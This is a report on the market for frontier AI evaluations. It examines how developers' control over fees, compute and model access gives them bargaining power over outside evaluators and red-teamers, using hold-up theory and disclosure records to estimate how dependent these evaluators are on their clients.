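# The buying power of frontier AI developers over the firms that evaluate and red-team their models

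## Who buys AI evaluations, who sells them and who pays

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), run most of these tests themselves. For the rest, they turn to evaluators, outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon. Many evaluators also red-team models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave or fail in order to find their weaknesses.

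The market for AI evaluations is small. Its few buyers are the companies whose products are being tested, and they also own the unreleased models that evaluators most need access to. The sellers are tiny by comparison. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of testing, with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators. Several of the paper's contributors work at evaluators, and they relied on their own experience where they found no published source, so a fair amount of what outsiders know about this market comes from its sellers.

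### From request to system card

The developer usually initiates an engagement with an outside evaluator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, quotes OpenAI as saying at the time that it would work with outside testers if it decided that a release "warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". The paper gave OpenAI 25% on the item for outside replication of its tests.

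Developers want different things from these engagements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, lists three: a check on work the developer has already done, a new test using the evaluator's own methods, and extra expertise or capacity for the developer's internal testing. The last is ordinary contract work. Readers often can't tell which of these a company means by "third-party testing" in its documents. The difference matters because an evaluator that chose its own methods had more opportunity to find something unwelcome.

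According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately and from scratch, and outsiders rarely see the terms on scope, access or the right to publish. Evaluators also keep some information confidential. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which METR uses to classify information that includes its relationships with AI companies and its funding.

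Once the contract is in place, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model. Before a release, this is often a checkpoint, a version saved during training that may differ from the one released. Most evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and read the outputs. Deeper access might include the model's written-out reasoning, or a variant without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not extended to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's own safeguards work. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks before their report is due or the model is released. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) said that this time had sometimes shrunk to days.

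Evaluators do several kinds of work. In the first half of 2026, METR reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports and had a staff member spend three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

The developer normally sees the findings before the public does. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve or refuse the disclosure of non-public evidence but, according to METR, had no editorial control over the public version. Many findings reach the public as a few lines written by the developer in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer doesn't always name the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues note that Google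 DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without saying who did it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposed a checklist to fill such gaps. Each report would state who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, what methods and resources it used, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

### The kinds of evaluator

Some evaluators are venture-funded firms. Irregular tests how well models can hack, Gray Swan attacks models' safeguards, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. These firms' investors expect growth, which has to come from customers.

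Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive or scheme, has moved towards this group. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and philanthropy still covers part of its governance and research costs. Apollo also set up a separate product team to build tools for monitoring AI agents. The team gives priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so a frontier developer could be both the subject of an Apollo evaluation and a customer for its software. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved two seats on its planned larger board for directors who are independent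 of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

Large consultancies are also in this market through units such as Faculty, which Accenture owns. No AI developer is likely to account for much of the revenue of a parent that size, although a big client may matter more to the people running the unit.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations and, to a small extent, by a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines gifts from people who work at frontier developers. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy that allowed gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of the total. Transluce, which specialises in examining the internals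 of models, is also a nonprofit.

Governments run their own evaluators. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. AISI started its evaluation team in November 2023, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. Both institutions have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

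An evaluator's legal form is a poor guide to who pays it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and runs benchmarks, does commissioned work as well as public research. According to its *Support us* page, it aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that donors don't subsidise clients, and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship. METR is also a nonprofit, but it takes no fee for its risk assessments. AISI is one of METR's funders, so public money reaches private evaluators too. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes evaluations by who builds them: governments, governments with contractors, outside groups with grants, or AI companies. A private firm that a developer pays to build tests does not fit neatly into these categories.

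### What a developer can give

Evaluators live on four kinds of support, and a developer can withdraw three of them.

Fees are the plainest. The developer pays for the work, as it would pay a law firm.

Free computing power is a payment in kind. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and a long evaluation can use a great many. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less. Barnes has said that METR is "definitely not immune" from conflicting incentives, and she listed free model access among them.

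A developer can also give an evaluator access to a model without providing money or tokens. This requires little of the developer, but no donor can buy a substitute for an unreleased model, so an evaluator that refuses every fee can still depend on the company it is testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

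The fourth kind of funding comes from grants, donations, taxes, investment, or sales to customers other than developers. It reduces a developer's financial power over an evaluator, but not the power that comes from controlling access to its models.

A commissioned evaluation is one that a developer requests or agrees to, and some involve no payment. Evaluators have begun to write rules about their dependence on developers for access and money. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Apollo, Irregular, Gray Swan and Goodfire were not among the founders. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have since proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

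### Issuer-pays

Economists call an arrangement "issuer-pays" when the party being assessed both chooses and pays its assessor. The term comes from credit ratings. A bank that wants to sell bonds hires an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate them. Investors rely on the rating, but the bank pays for it and can take its next bond to a more generous agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed in value. Critics have since blamed the issuer-pays arrangement, along with errors in the agencies' models.

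In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call the same arrangement in AI "auditee pays". They say that assessment organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, and warn that competition for these contracts could reduce audits to rubber stamps. They recommend no alternative because, they say, there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one, in which a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators as they reached milestones. The administrator would not see the findings, since knowing them might threaten its impartiality.

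The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect in two ways. First, under the issuer-pays model the bond issuer both chooses and pays the rating agency, but a developer can choose its assessor without paying it, as those that work with METR do. Second, unrated bonds are hard to sell because many large investors are not allowed to hold them, whereas developers have mostly been free to release models that no outsider has examined. A developer can therefore walk away from an awkward assessor more easily than a bond issuer can. The law has begun to limit this freedom. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also provides for outside evaluation.

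### A first map of the money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct attempt to trace who runs and funds published evaluations. It matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

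Few outside organizations evaluate frontier AI models, and the same ones appear in different developers' system cards. In some cases, developers fund the evaluators that help test their models. A few recurring funders also provide a larger share of the money for outside evaluation than would be expected by chance.

The recurring sources include foundations and governments as well as companies, so the result doesn't show that developers supply most of the money. The clustering is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show what share of any evaluator's income comes from one client. A count of evaluations also gives a two-day check the same weight as a two-month study.

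The study's map contains only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. It more likely understates money from developers than overstates it, because foundations and governments tend to publish their grants, while contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential. The map also can't include an evaluation that a developer left out of its system card.

### Price, scope and reporting

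Developers' buying power could lower the prices evaluators get for their work. Economists call a market with few buyers, each large enough to influence the terms, an oligopsony. An evaluator that turns down a poor offer in such a market has few other buyers, and it may hesitate to invest in tests that only those few would want. This pressure falls on evaluators that charge for their work, so it doesn't apply to METR, which takes no fee.

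The developer sets the scope of an evaluation by deciding which checkpoint to share, for how long and with what limits. Those decisions affect evaluators that take no fee as much as those that do.

The effect on reporting is the hardest to observe. An evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "may face" such pressure, but they argue from incentives and do not document cases. The pressure would not always favour reassuring findings. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht argues that developers have used moderately frightening results about their models' capabilities to their own advantage, through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. If he is right, alarming findings in a system card are weak evidence that the evaluator was free to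 publish whatever it found.

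## How having few buyers affects prices and investment

Economists who write about powerful buyers often have farming in mind, where a few large companies buy from many small producers. May and Lee (2022) explain in *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, a background paper for the OECD, that buyers in this kind of market, an oligopsony, lower the price by buying less. A meatpacker that cuts its orders pays less for every animal it still buys, and some cattle that would have been worth raising never reach the market.

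When there are also few sellers, the two sides negotiate, and a buyer can often get a lower price just by threatening to buy less. May and Lee call this bargaining power. It first moves money from the seller to the buyer. Others have little reason to mind unless the lower price also changes what the seller can afford to do.

AI testing has one market with many sellers and another with few. Developers can recruit individual experts from a fairly large pool. For example, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from a single platform, micro1. Organisations that can plan and run a whole evaluation of a frontier model are much rarer. Brundage and colleagues add that these organisations often specialise in particular risks, so a developer that wants a biological-weapons test can't simply hire a firm that tests for hacking instead.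 A specialist evaluator's price is therefore better described as the result of bargaining.

### How the two sides set a price

In *The Economics of Buyer Power*, Inderst describes the usual way to model a negotiation between a buyer and a supplier. The two sides divide the value that remains after subtracting their outside options, meaning what each could get without the deal. A developer could test the model in-house, hire a different evaluator, or release the model with no outside test. A vendor could work for another developer, a bank or a government.

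In symbols:

S = v − c − d_b − d_s

p = c + d_s + βS

Here v is the test's value to the developer (the buyer) and c is its cost to the vendor (the seller). Their outside options are d_b and d_s, each net of its own costs. S is the gain from making the deal, β is the vendor's share of that gain (between 0 and 1), and p is the price.

Suppose that a test is worth 10 to the developer and costs the vendor 2, in any unit of money. They split the gain equally (β = 0.5), and the vendor has no other work. If the developer also had no alternative, the gain would be 8 and the price 6. If the developer could get a value of 6 from testing in-house, the gain from hiring the vendor would be only 2, and the price would fall to 3. If the vendor then found other work that would earn it a profit of 1, the price would rise to 3.5.

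The vendor's share, β, also determines whose alternative affects the price more. Each unit of improvement in the developer's in-house testing lowers the price by β, while each unit of profit the vendor could earn elsewhere raises it by 1 − β. New customers therefore help a vendor most when its share is small. For a vendor with a β of 0.2, each extra unit of profit available elsewhere would raise the price by 0.8.

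These formulas do not include the developer's size. Size can help a buyer, because a large company usually has better alternatives, but Inderst notes that buyers can also be powerful because they are gatekeepers. Frontier developers are gatekeepers for their unreleased models. Inderst also raises the possibility that a buyer could have considerable power over a supplier while accounting for only a small fraction of the supplier's business.

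Developers can use their own staff instead of outside evaluators, and staff ran most of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted. It's less clear how good a substitute they are. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but don't replace them. On that view, a developer that turns down an outside evaluator still has its own results, but loses some extra expertise and a second opinion from people it doesn't employ. It would probably miss the second opinion if it wanted to convince a sceptical customer, but might not miss it much if it mainly wanted to know whether its model can hack.

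A buyer can also weaken the seller's alternatives. May and Lee note that strong buyers sometimes insist that a supplier not deal with their competitors. In the example above, if an exclusivity clause made the vendor give up its other work, the price would fall back from 3.5 to 3. Even without such a clause, a vendor might turn down a second developer because the first one worries about its secrets.

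### When the vendor has to invest first

In practice, a vendor incurs some of its costs before the price is final, so it can lose money by walking away from a deal. The analysis so far has assumed that it loses nothing.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to show how a buyer can push down the price after a supplier has invested. The owner of the press has fixed costs of $4,000 a day and running costs of $1,500 a day. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner breaks even. Once the owner has installed the press, the next-best customer at that location would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then find an excuse to offer a little over $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to switch customers.

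The publisher has taken almost $2,000 a day that the owner needed to pay for the press. Economists call this money a quasi-rent, which is the income a supplier would lose if a client left, minus the costs it would avoid. Hold-up is using someone's earlier investment to force worse terms on them.

A perfect contract would prevent this, but the economist Oliver Williamson argued in the 1970s that such contracts are often impossible to write because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986) formalized this idea in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. In their model, two firms first make investments that are worth more inside their relationship than outside it. Later, once they know what they need, they negotiate over whatever the contract left open. Whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. If a publisher unexpectedly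 wants a second print run, for example, the owner of the press can refuse or charge extra. Each firm anticipates this and invests less if it expects the other to capture much of the benefit.

The developer owns the model, so it decides whether to grant an extra week of access or a newer checkpoint if the contract doesn't cover them. The evaluator owns its tests unless it signs over the rights, so it should care a lot about whether it can reuse them for other clients under the contract.

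The bargaining model shows how hold-up could stop a useful test. The test is still worth 10 to the developer and still costs the vendor 2, but the vendor must now spend 1.5 of that on connecting to the developer's systems before they agree on a price. In-house testing is worth 7 to the developer. When they negotiate, the vendor can avoid only the remaining 0.5 by walking away, so the gain to split is 10 − 0.5 − 7 = 2.5. Splitting it equally gives a price of 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, which is less than the vendor's full cost of 2. A vendor that expects this result doesn't start the work, even though the test, after subtracting its full cost, would have been worth 1 more than in-house testing.

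| Situation | Price | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testing worth 7, price agreed before the set-up | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| In-house testing worth 7, price agreed after the set-up | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| In-house testing worth 6, price agreed after the set-up | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| In-house testing worth 7, price agreed after the set-up, which could also earn 1 from another client | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Hold-up doesn't stop every test. With these numbers, the vendor invests as long as in-house testing is worth no more than 6.5, but its test is worth making whenever in-house testing is worth less than 8. Hold-up prevents the tests in between, where the vendor adds something to what the developer could do alone, but not much. The developer loses too. If it could have committed to a price of 2.5, it would have kept 7.5 from the test instead of the 7 it gets in-house.

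This result depends on how the two sides bargain. In some other models, in-house testing only guarantees the developer a minimum. There, the two sides would split the whole gain equally unless that left the developer with less than 7. Under this rule the price would be 3, and the vendor would invest. The example shows that hold-up could happen between an evaluator and a developer, but the size of the effect is unknown.

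Researchers have tested the theory mostly by studying when companies buy their suppliers or make things themselves. Many studies found that companies do this more often when contracts are hard to write, as the theory predicts, but very few measured whether investment suffered. A demanding buyer may instead push its suppliers to invest more, because a supplier with better methods is harder to replace. Inderst calls this "keeping on toes". An evaluator that can find problems the developer's own staff miss makes in-house testing a less valuable alternative, so the evaluator can charge more.

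### What the vendor could reuse

The risk of hold-up depends on how much of an evaluator's investment would lose its value if one developer left. A secure room built to that developer's specifications would lose most of its value, as would software connecting the evaluator's tests to the developer's private tools and the months spent getting staff through the developer's vetting. The evaluator could reuse its test questions, its general software for running them and most of what its staff have learned. It could also reuse a secure facility that met a standard shared by several developers, or a government security clearance that more than one client accepted.

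Most evaluators have probably not had to make large investments of the first kind, because they have only black-box access. Even black-box testing requires evaluators to do some work for each developer. Brundage and colleagues describe new reasoning settings that broke evaluators' assumptions without warning, and bugs that appeared only after hours of testing. But an evaluator can reuse most of this set-up for another model.

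*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes evaluators working with a developer's live internal systems as a promising but underdeveloped approach. This deeper access would require evaluators to learn tools and procedures that no other client uses. The evaluations most useful to outsiders for understanding a developer's safeguards may therefore leave the evaluator most exposed to hold-up.

Reusable tests are also a risky investment because they lose value over time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. It becomes less useful as models improve, and this happens faster if developers train on it or on similar questions. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. An evaluator that hopes to sell a private test set several times could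 therefore lose later sales by showing it to one client.

### Long contracts, retainers and payment in advance

A long contract can fix the price before the vendor spends anything. In the example, both sides would prefer to agree on a price of 2.5 at the start. But neither knows what the developer's next model will be able to do or which tests it will need, so a contract for several years would have to leave much of the work undefined. They could still agree on a daily rate, a minimum amount of work and who decides what to test.

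A retainer, a regular fee for keeping staff available, helps an evaluator cover the salaries it owes whether or not a test goes ahead. May and Lee note that suppliers are more vulnerable when their costs don't fall much when their sales do. They also describe supermarkets that used their bargaining power to make suppliers pay for wasted stock, even when the supermarkets were better placed to prevent the waste. A developer does something similar if it delivers a checkpoint two weeks late and leaves the evaluator to pay staff who have no work to do.

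The developer could also pay for the set-up separately. With the numbers above, a set-up fee between 0.25 and 1.25 would leave both sides better off than having no test, even if they negotiated the rest of the price later. The fee has to depend on the vendor doing the set-up, because otherwise the vendor would do better to keep the money and build nothing.

Klein and colleagues observed that companies often rely on the threat of losing future business to enforce promises, because going to court is slow and expensive. There are few frontier developers and few evaluators, so word of a broken promise could spread quickly. But the threat works best against the side that needs the other more. A developer with good in-house testers may not worry much about losing a vendor, while a vendor with three possible clients will worry a great deal about losing one. That worry could also affect what the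 vendor reports.

The remedy Klein and colleagues discuss most is for one side to buy the other or for the buyer to do the work itself. They point out that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally didn't, since a publisher has time to find another printer and a newspaper doesn't. Pre-release evaluation is more like newspaper printing because the developer needs an answer within weeks, so the theory would predict a lot of in-house testing. System cards fit this prediction, although developers also have other reasons to keep tests in-house, such as secrecy. But this remedy defeats the purpose of an outside evaluation, because an evaluator owned by the developer no longer offers an independent opinion.

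Most developers do some of the testing themselves and buy the rest. The survey essay *Vertical Integration* (2010) calls this kind of arrangement dual sourcing and lists it with long-term contracts and joint ventures as an alternative to full ownership. Dual sourcing protects the developer from a difficult supplier but doesn't protect the supplier, since the developer's own team is the main reason it can drop the supplier.

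It isn't clear how often evaluators get any of these protections. The two sides usually start each contract from scratch, and Brundage and colleagues describe the assessments as one-off snapshots. That sounds more like a series of single purchases than a long-term relationship, though an evaluator could also write a separate report for each model under a retainer or longer agreement.

OpenAI's post *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses the confidentiality and publication terms the company uses with outside testers. According to Stan Ventures' summary of the post, OpenAI compensates assessors with either funding or subsidised computing power, and payment doesn't depend on whether the results are favourable. This rule removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't protect an evaluator from hold-up, which depends on when the developer commits to pay and whether it can change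 the terms later. Subsidised computing power is also less flexible than cash, because an evaluator can't use it to pay salaries between projects.

Developers could reduce the problem by letting evaluators reuse more of their set-up across clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies invest jointly in testing infrastructure, as companies have done for food safety. If several developers accepted the same secure facility and vetting process, an evaluator that lost one client could use most of its investment for the next. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed baseline terms could help in a smaller way, by reducing how much each evaluator has to negotiate alone.

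Evaluators that charge no fee can also face a form of hold-up. If METR spends months preparing a test with donors' money, the developer can then offer less access than METR expected.

### Are scarce evaluators powerful?

Evaluators arguably have more power than this suggests, because people who can test frontier models well are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues say the field needs more training to relieve a shortage of talent. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), which covered the launch of Brundage's institute, AVERI, also raised the problem of finding enough qualified auditors. Apollo Research gave fast-growing demand as a reason for becoming a company.

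Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect the shortage to get worse. Ordinary experts can write easy and moderately difficult test questions, but as models improve, only harder questions can distinguish the best ones, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so keeping a test useful becomes more expensive with each generation of models. Their argument is about people who write benchmark questions. It probably applies to red-teamers as well, since finding a weakness in a well-defended model also takes unusual skill, but they didn't try to show that.

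In the bargaining model, scarcity can improve a vendor's outside option, because other developers may compete for its time. It can also worsen the developer's outside option, because the developer may have no other evaluator to turn to. But a shortage of outside evaluators doesn't stop the developer from testing in-house. If in-house testing is worth 6, the developer will never pay more than 4 for an outside test worth 10, however rare the vendor's skills are.

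The scarcity argument is therefore much stronger when a customer, an insurer or a law requires an outside assessment. If the developer's own results had no value, the price in the example would double from 3 to 6, even if the vendor had no other work. Most developers have not had to get outside assessments, although legal requirements are starting to change this.

Scarcity also raises the vendor's costs, because people who can evaluate frontier models can often work for frontier developers instead, and the vendor has to pay enough to keep them. Suppose higher salaries increase the cost of the test from 2 to 3, while in-house testing is still worth 6. The price rises from 3 to 3.5, but the vendor's profit falls from 1 to 0.5. A vendor could therefore charge very high fees and still have little bargaining power, so fees alone are a poor measure of it.

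If scarcity had given evaluators bargaining power, they would probably have used some of it to get better working conditions. But Brundage and colleagues describe poor conditions, in which evaluators have little time and face strict limits on how quickly they can query a model. Some of this could have other causes, since a developer in a hurry to release a model may give its own testers too little time as well. Still, these conditions make it hard to conclude that evaluators have more bargaining power than developers.

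More evaluators would be good for developers and the public but not necessarily for the existing evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend accreditation and a way of matching evaluators with AI companies. Accreditation would make it easier for a good evaluator to find a second client and for a developer to find a second evaluator. Which effect is larger would depend on whether new evaluators offer the same tests as existing ones or different tests.

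### What evaluations cost

Actual fees would show how much of this happens in practice, but the contracts that contain them are almost always confidential. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, which gives some indication of one seller's prices but no figure.

More information is available about the cost of running a test. Tech Jack Solutions' *EvalEval Coalition* reports the coalition's estimate that one run of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a set of tests for AI agents, cost about $40,000. The run covered nine models and 21,730 attempts at tasks, so it cost about $4,400 per model, or a little under $2 per attempt. The cost varied by a factor of 33 depending on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The $40,000 estimate is second-hand and covers a standard benchmark, and it doesn't include the staff time needed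 to design a new test or attack a model by hand.

These running costs are large enough to affect how much of a fee the vendor has left to spend. If a developer paid a vendor $100,000 but charged it $40,000 for the computing power it needed, the vendor would have $60,000 for salaries and everything else, instead of the $100,000 it would have if the computing power were free.

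## Estimating how much of a vendor's revenue comes from a few developers

A vendor that earns 5% of its revenue from one developer can refuse a bad offer more easily than one that earns 50%. Accounting researchers call this share "client importance". Evaluators seldom publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it from records made for other purposes.

### The 10% rule

Listed companies in the United States must disclose their dependence on big customers. *Disclosure Of Major Customers In The Health Care Industry* (Mcewen, 1990) traces the rule to 1979, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, required companies to disclose their relationships with any customer that contributed 10% or more of revenue. The board had recognised that relying on a few customers could harm a company.

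The current standard, ASC 280, keeps this test. A company must report that it has such a customer, how much the customer paid and which parts of the business earned the money, according to an accountancy practice question on the exam-preparation site Fatskills. Companies under common control count as one customer, so Google and Google DeepMind wouldn't count separately. Each government also counts as one customer.

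The company doesn't have to name the customer. *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* discusses one reason to keep the name secret, which is that revealing it could help private competitors that don't have to disclose anything similar. Some companies may also disclose too little about their major customers. EY (2026) reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, frequently ask companies whether these disclosures are adequate.

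ASC 280 applies to public entities and only encourages private companies and nonprofits to follow it, as *ASC 280 Segment Reporting* explains. It therefore doesn't bind Irregular, Gray Swan, Apollo or METR. It wouldn't reveal much about Faculty either, because the test applies to the total revenue of its parent, Accenture.

A developer's own stock market listing wouldn't help much either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. If the listing goes ahead, the rule will cover Anthropic's customers but not the evaluators it pays.

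An evaluator could volunteer the share without the name. With only four or five likely clients, though, readers might guess who it was.

### What each kind of record can prove

Company accounts are the best place to find total revenue, but private companies in the US generally don't have to publish them. UK companies file accounts at Companies House, the public register, but small ones can usually leave out the profit and loss account. The balance sheet shows what the company owned and owed at the end of the year, but a rise in cash could have come from a client, an investor or a grant.

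It's also easy to pick up the wrong company's accounts. Companies House's *APOLLO RESEARCH LTD* lists a single director, appointed in April 2022, who isn't one of the executives that the evaluator Apollo Research names. *Apollo Research Ltd*, a page on CorpSignals, which repackages company data, shows a company of that name applying to leave the register. This is apparently a different business from the evaluator, and anyone who mistook its accounts for the evaluator's would conclude that the evaluator was tiny and about to close.

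US nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, which separates donations from fees for services. The fee total is an upper limit on what developers pay in fees, so if fees make up 3% of a nonprofit's revenue, developers' fees can't make up more than 3%. But a gift from a developer would be counted as a donation, and the public version of the form usually omits donors' names.

A single year's return can also mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. A $20,000 fee would have been 0.2% of its revenue in 2023 and about 90% in 2024, but losing it would have mattered little in either year.

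Funding announcements show how much investors have put into a company, not what it has earned. They often give revenue growth without the starting revenue. For example, Inc. Russia reports that Vals, a start-up that developers pay to test their models, raised $40 million and now has eight times its 2025 revenue. Its staff grew from 8 to 25. If these figures cover the same period, revenue per employee rose about two and a half times, but outsiders can't tell whether it rose to $50,000 or $500,000.

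A customer's logo on a vendor's website shows some relationship between the two, which could be a large contract, a small trial or a project that ended last year. The website may also leave out clients that asked for secrecy.

System-card credits are better evidence that the work happened, because the developer writes them. They don't show that the developer paid for it, since METR receives credits without charging a fee. A developer can also use an evaluator's methods without hiring it. Irregular (2025) listed its system-card credits in its funding announcement, alongside Anthropic's and the UK government's use of SOLVE, Irregular's framework for assessing cyber risks. It also listed a citation in a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, which Google would not have had to pay for.

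Government contract registers are more useful because they name the client and list the contract's value. An award to an evaluator would help measure the revenue that doesn't come from developers. But the published value may be a maximum for several years' work, and security agencies don't publish everything they buy. An outsider would also need to know the evaluator's total revenue to calculate what share the award represents.

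A vendor's headcount gives a rough idea of its costs, and its job adverts can suggest what it expects to sell. Apollo has recruited engineers to run evaluations on major developers' models every couple of weeks, and others to help customers use its monitoring software. This suggests that Apollo works regularly for developers and hopes to earn income elsewhere, but the hiring doesn't show how much it has earned from either.

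### Turning a share into bounds

Suppose that *n* developers together supply a share *s* of a vendor's revenue. Their average share is *s*/*n*, and the largest can't be below the average:

s/n ≤ largest developer's share ≤ s

If four developers supply 80%, the largest supplies at least 20%. It could supply almost 80% if the other three pay very little.

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated the whole customer base is. It is the sum of the squares of every customer's share:

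H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

*N* is the total number of customers. The index is 1 for a vendor with one customer, 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for a vendor with four equal customers, and 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 for a vendor with twenty equal customers.

The index depends on how the four developers' 80% of revenue is split. If each pays 20% and the rest comes from many very small customers, the index is about 0.16. If they pay 50%, 20%, 5% and 5%, it is about 0.30, and the vendor would lose half its revenue, rather than a fifth, if its biggest client left. Vendors in both situations could name the same four clients on their websites, so a client list doesn't show how concentrated the revenue is.

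A long customer list can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a vendor has twenty clients, but four developers each provide 20% of its revenue and the other sixteen clients share the remaining 20%. Its index is also about 0.16, more than three times what it would be if all twenty paid the same amount.

If four developers supply 40% or more of a vendor's revenue, at least one of them must supply 10% or more. Under the disclosure rule, a listed vendor in that position would have to disclose at least one major customer.

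These calculations require a complete list of developers. In the example where developers supply 80% of revenue, an undisclosed fifth developer would lower the minimum share of the largest one from 20% to 16%. The calculations also don't account for the chance that several clients leave together. If a vendor leaked one developer's secrets, the others might stop working with it too, and the vendor could lose most of the 80% even if no developer supplied more than 20%.

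### Irregular

More is publicly known about Irregular's fundraising than about that of most evaluators. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and in September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported that the company had 25 employees and had raised the money in two rounds a few weeks apart, of about $30 million and $50 million.

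Irregular claimed "millions in annual revenue" at the time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* repeated the claim, but Sequoia had just invested in the company, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The founders told Calcalist that they had revenue from the largest AI labs, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Calcalist also listed the UK government as a client.

By September 2026, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a funding round that would value Irregular at $1.5 billion, though the terms could still change. In August, Globes had cited a CNBC report that put the company's 2025 valuation at $450 million.

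Neither valuation is much help in estimating revenue. A valuation of $1.5 billion would imply annual revenue of $75 million if investors were paying 20 times revenue, but only $10 million if they were paying 150 times. Investors also pay for expected growth, so a company's valuation can triple without its revenue tripling.

Headcount allows a rough estimate of costs. Globes' August article cited PitchBook, a data company, for a figure of about 35 employees, and The Indian Express reported roughly 45 the same month. In September, Nevo, the company's chief technology officer, told Globes that it had 50. The figures may differ because the company was hiring quickly or because PitchBook's was out of date.

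Suppose each employee costs between $150,000 and $300,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, and computing power, rent and other expenses add another 25% to that. These figures are assumptions, not reported data.

| Staff | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| 25 (September 2025) | $4.7 million to $9.4 million |
| 35 (August 2026, lowest count) | $6.6 million to $13.1 million |
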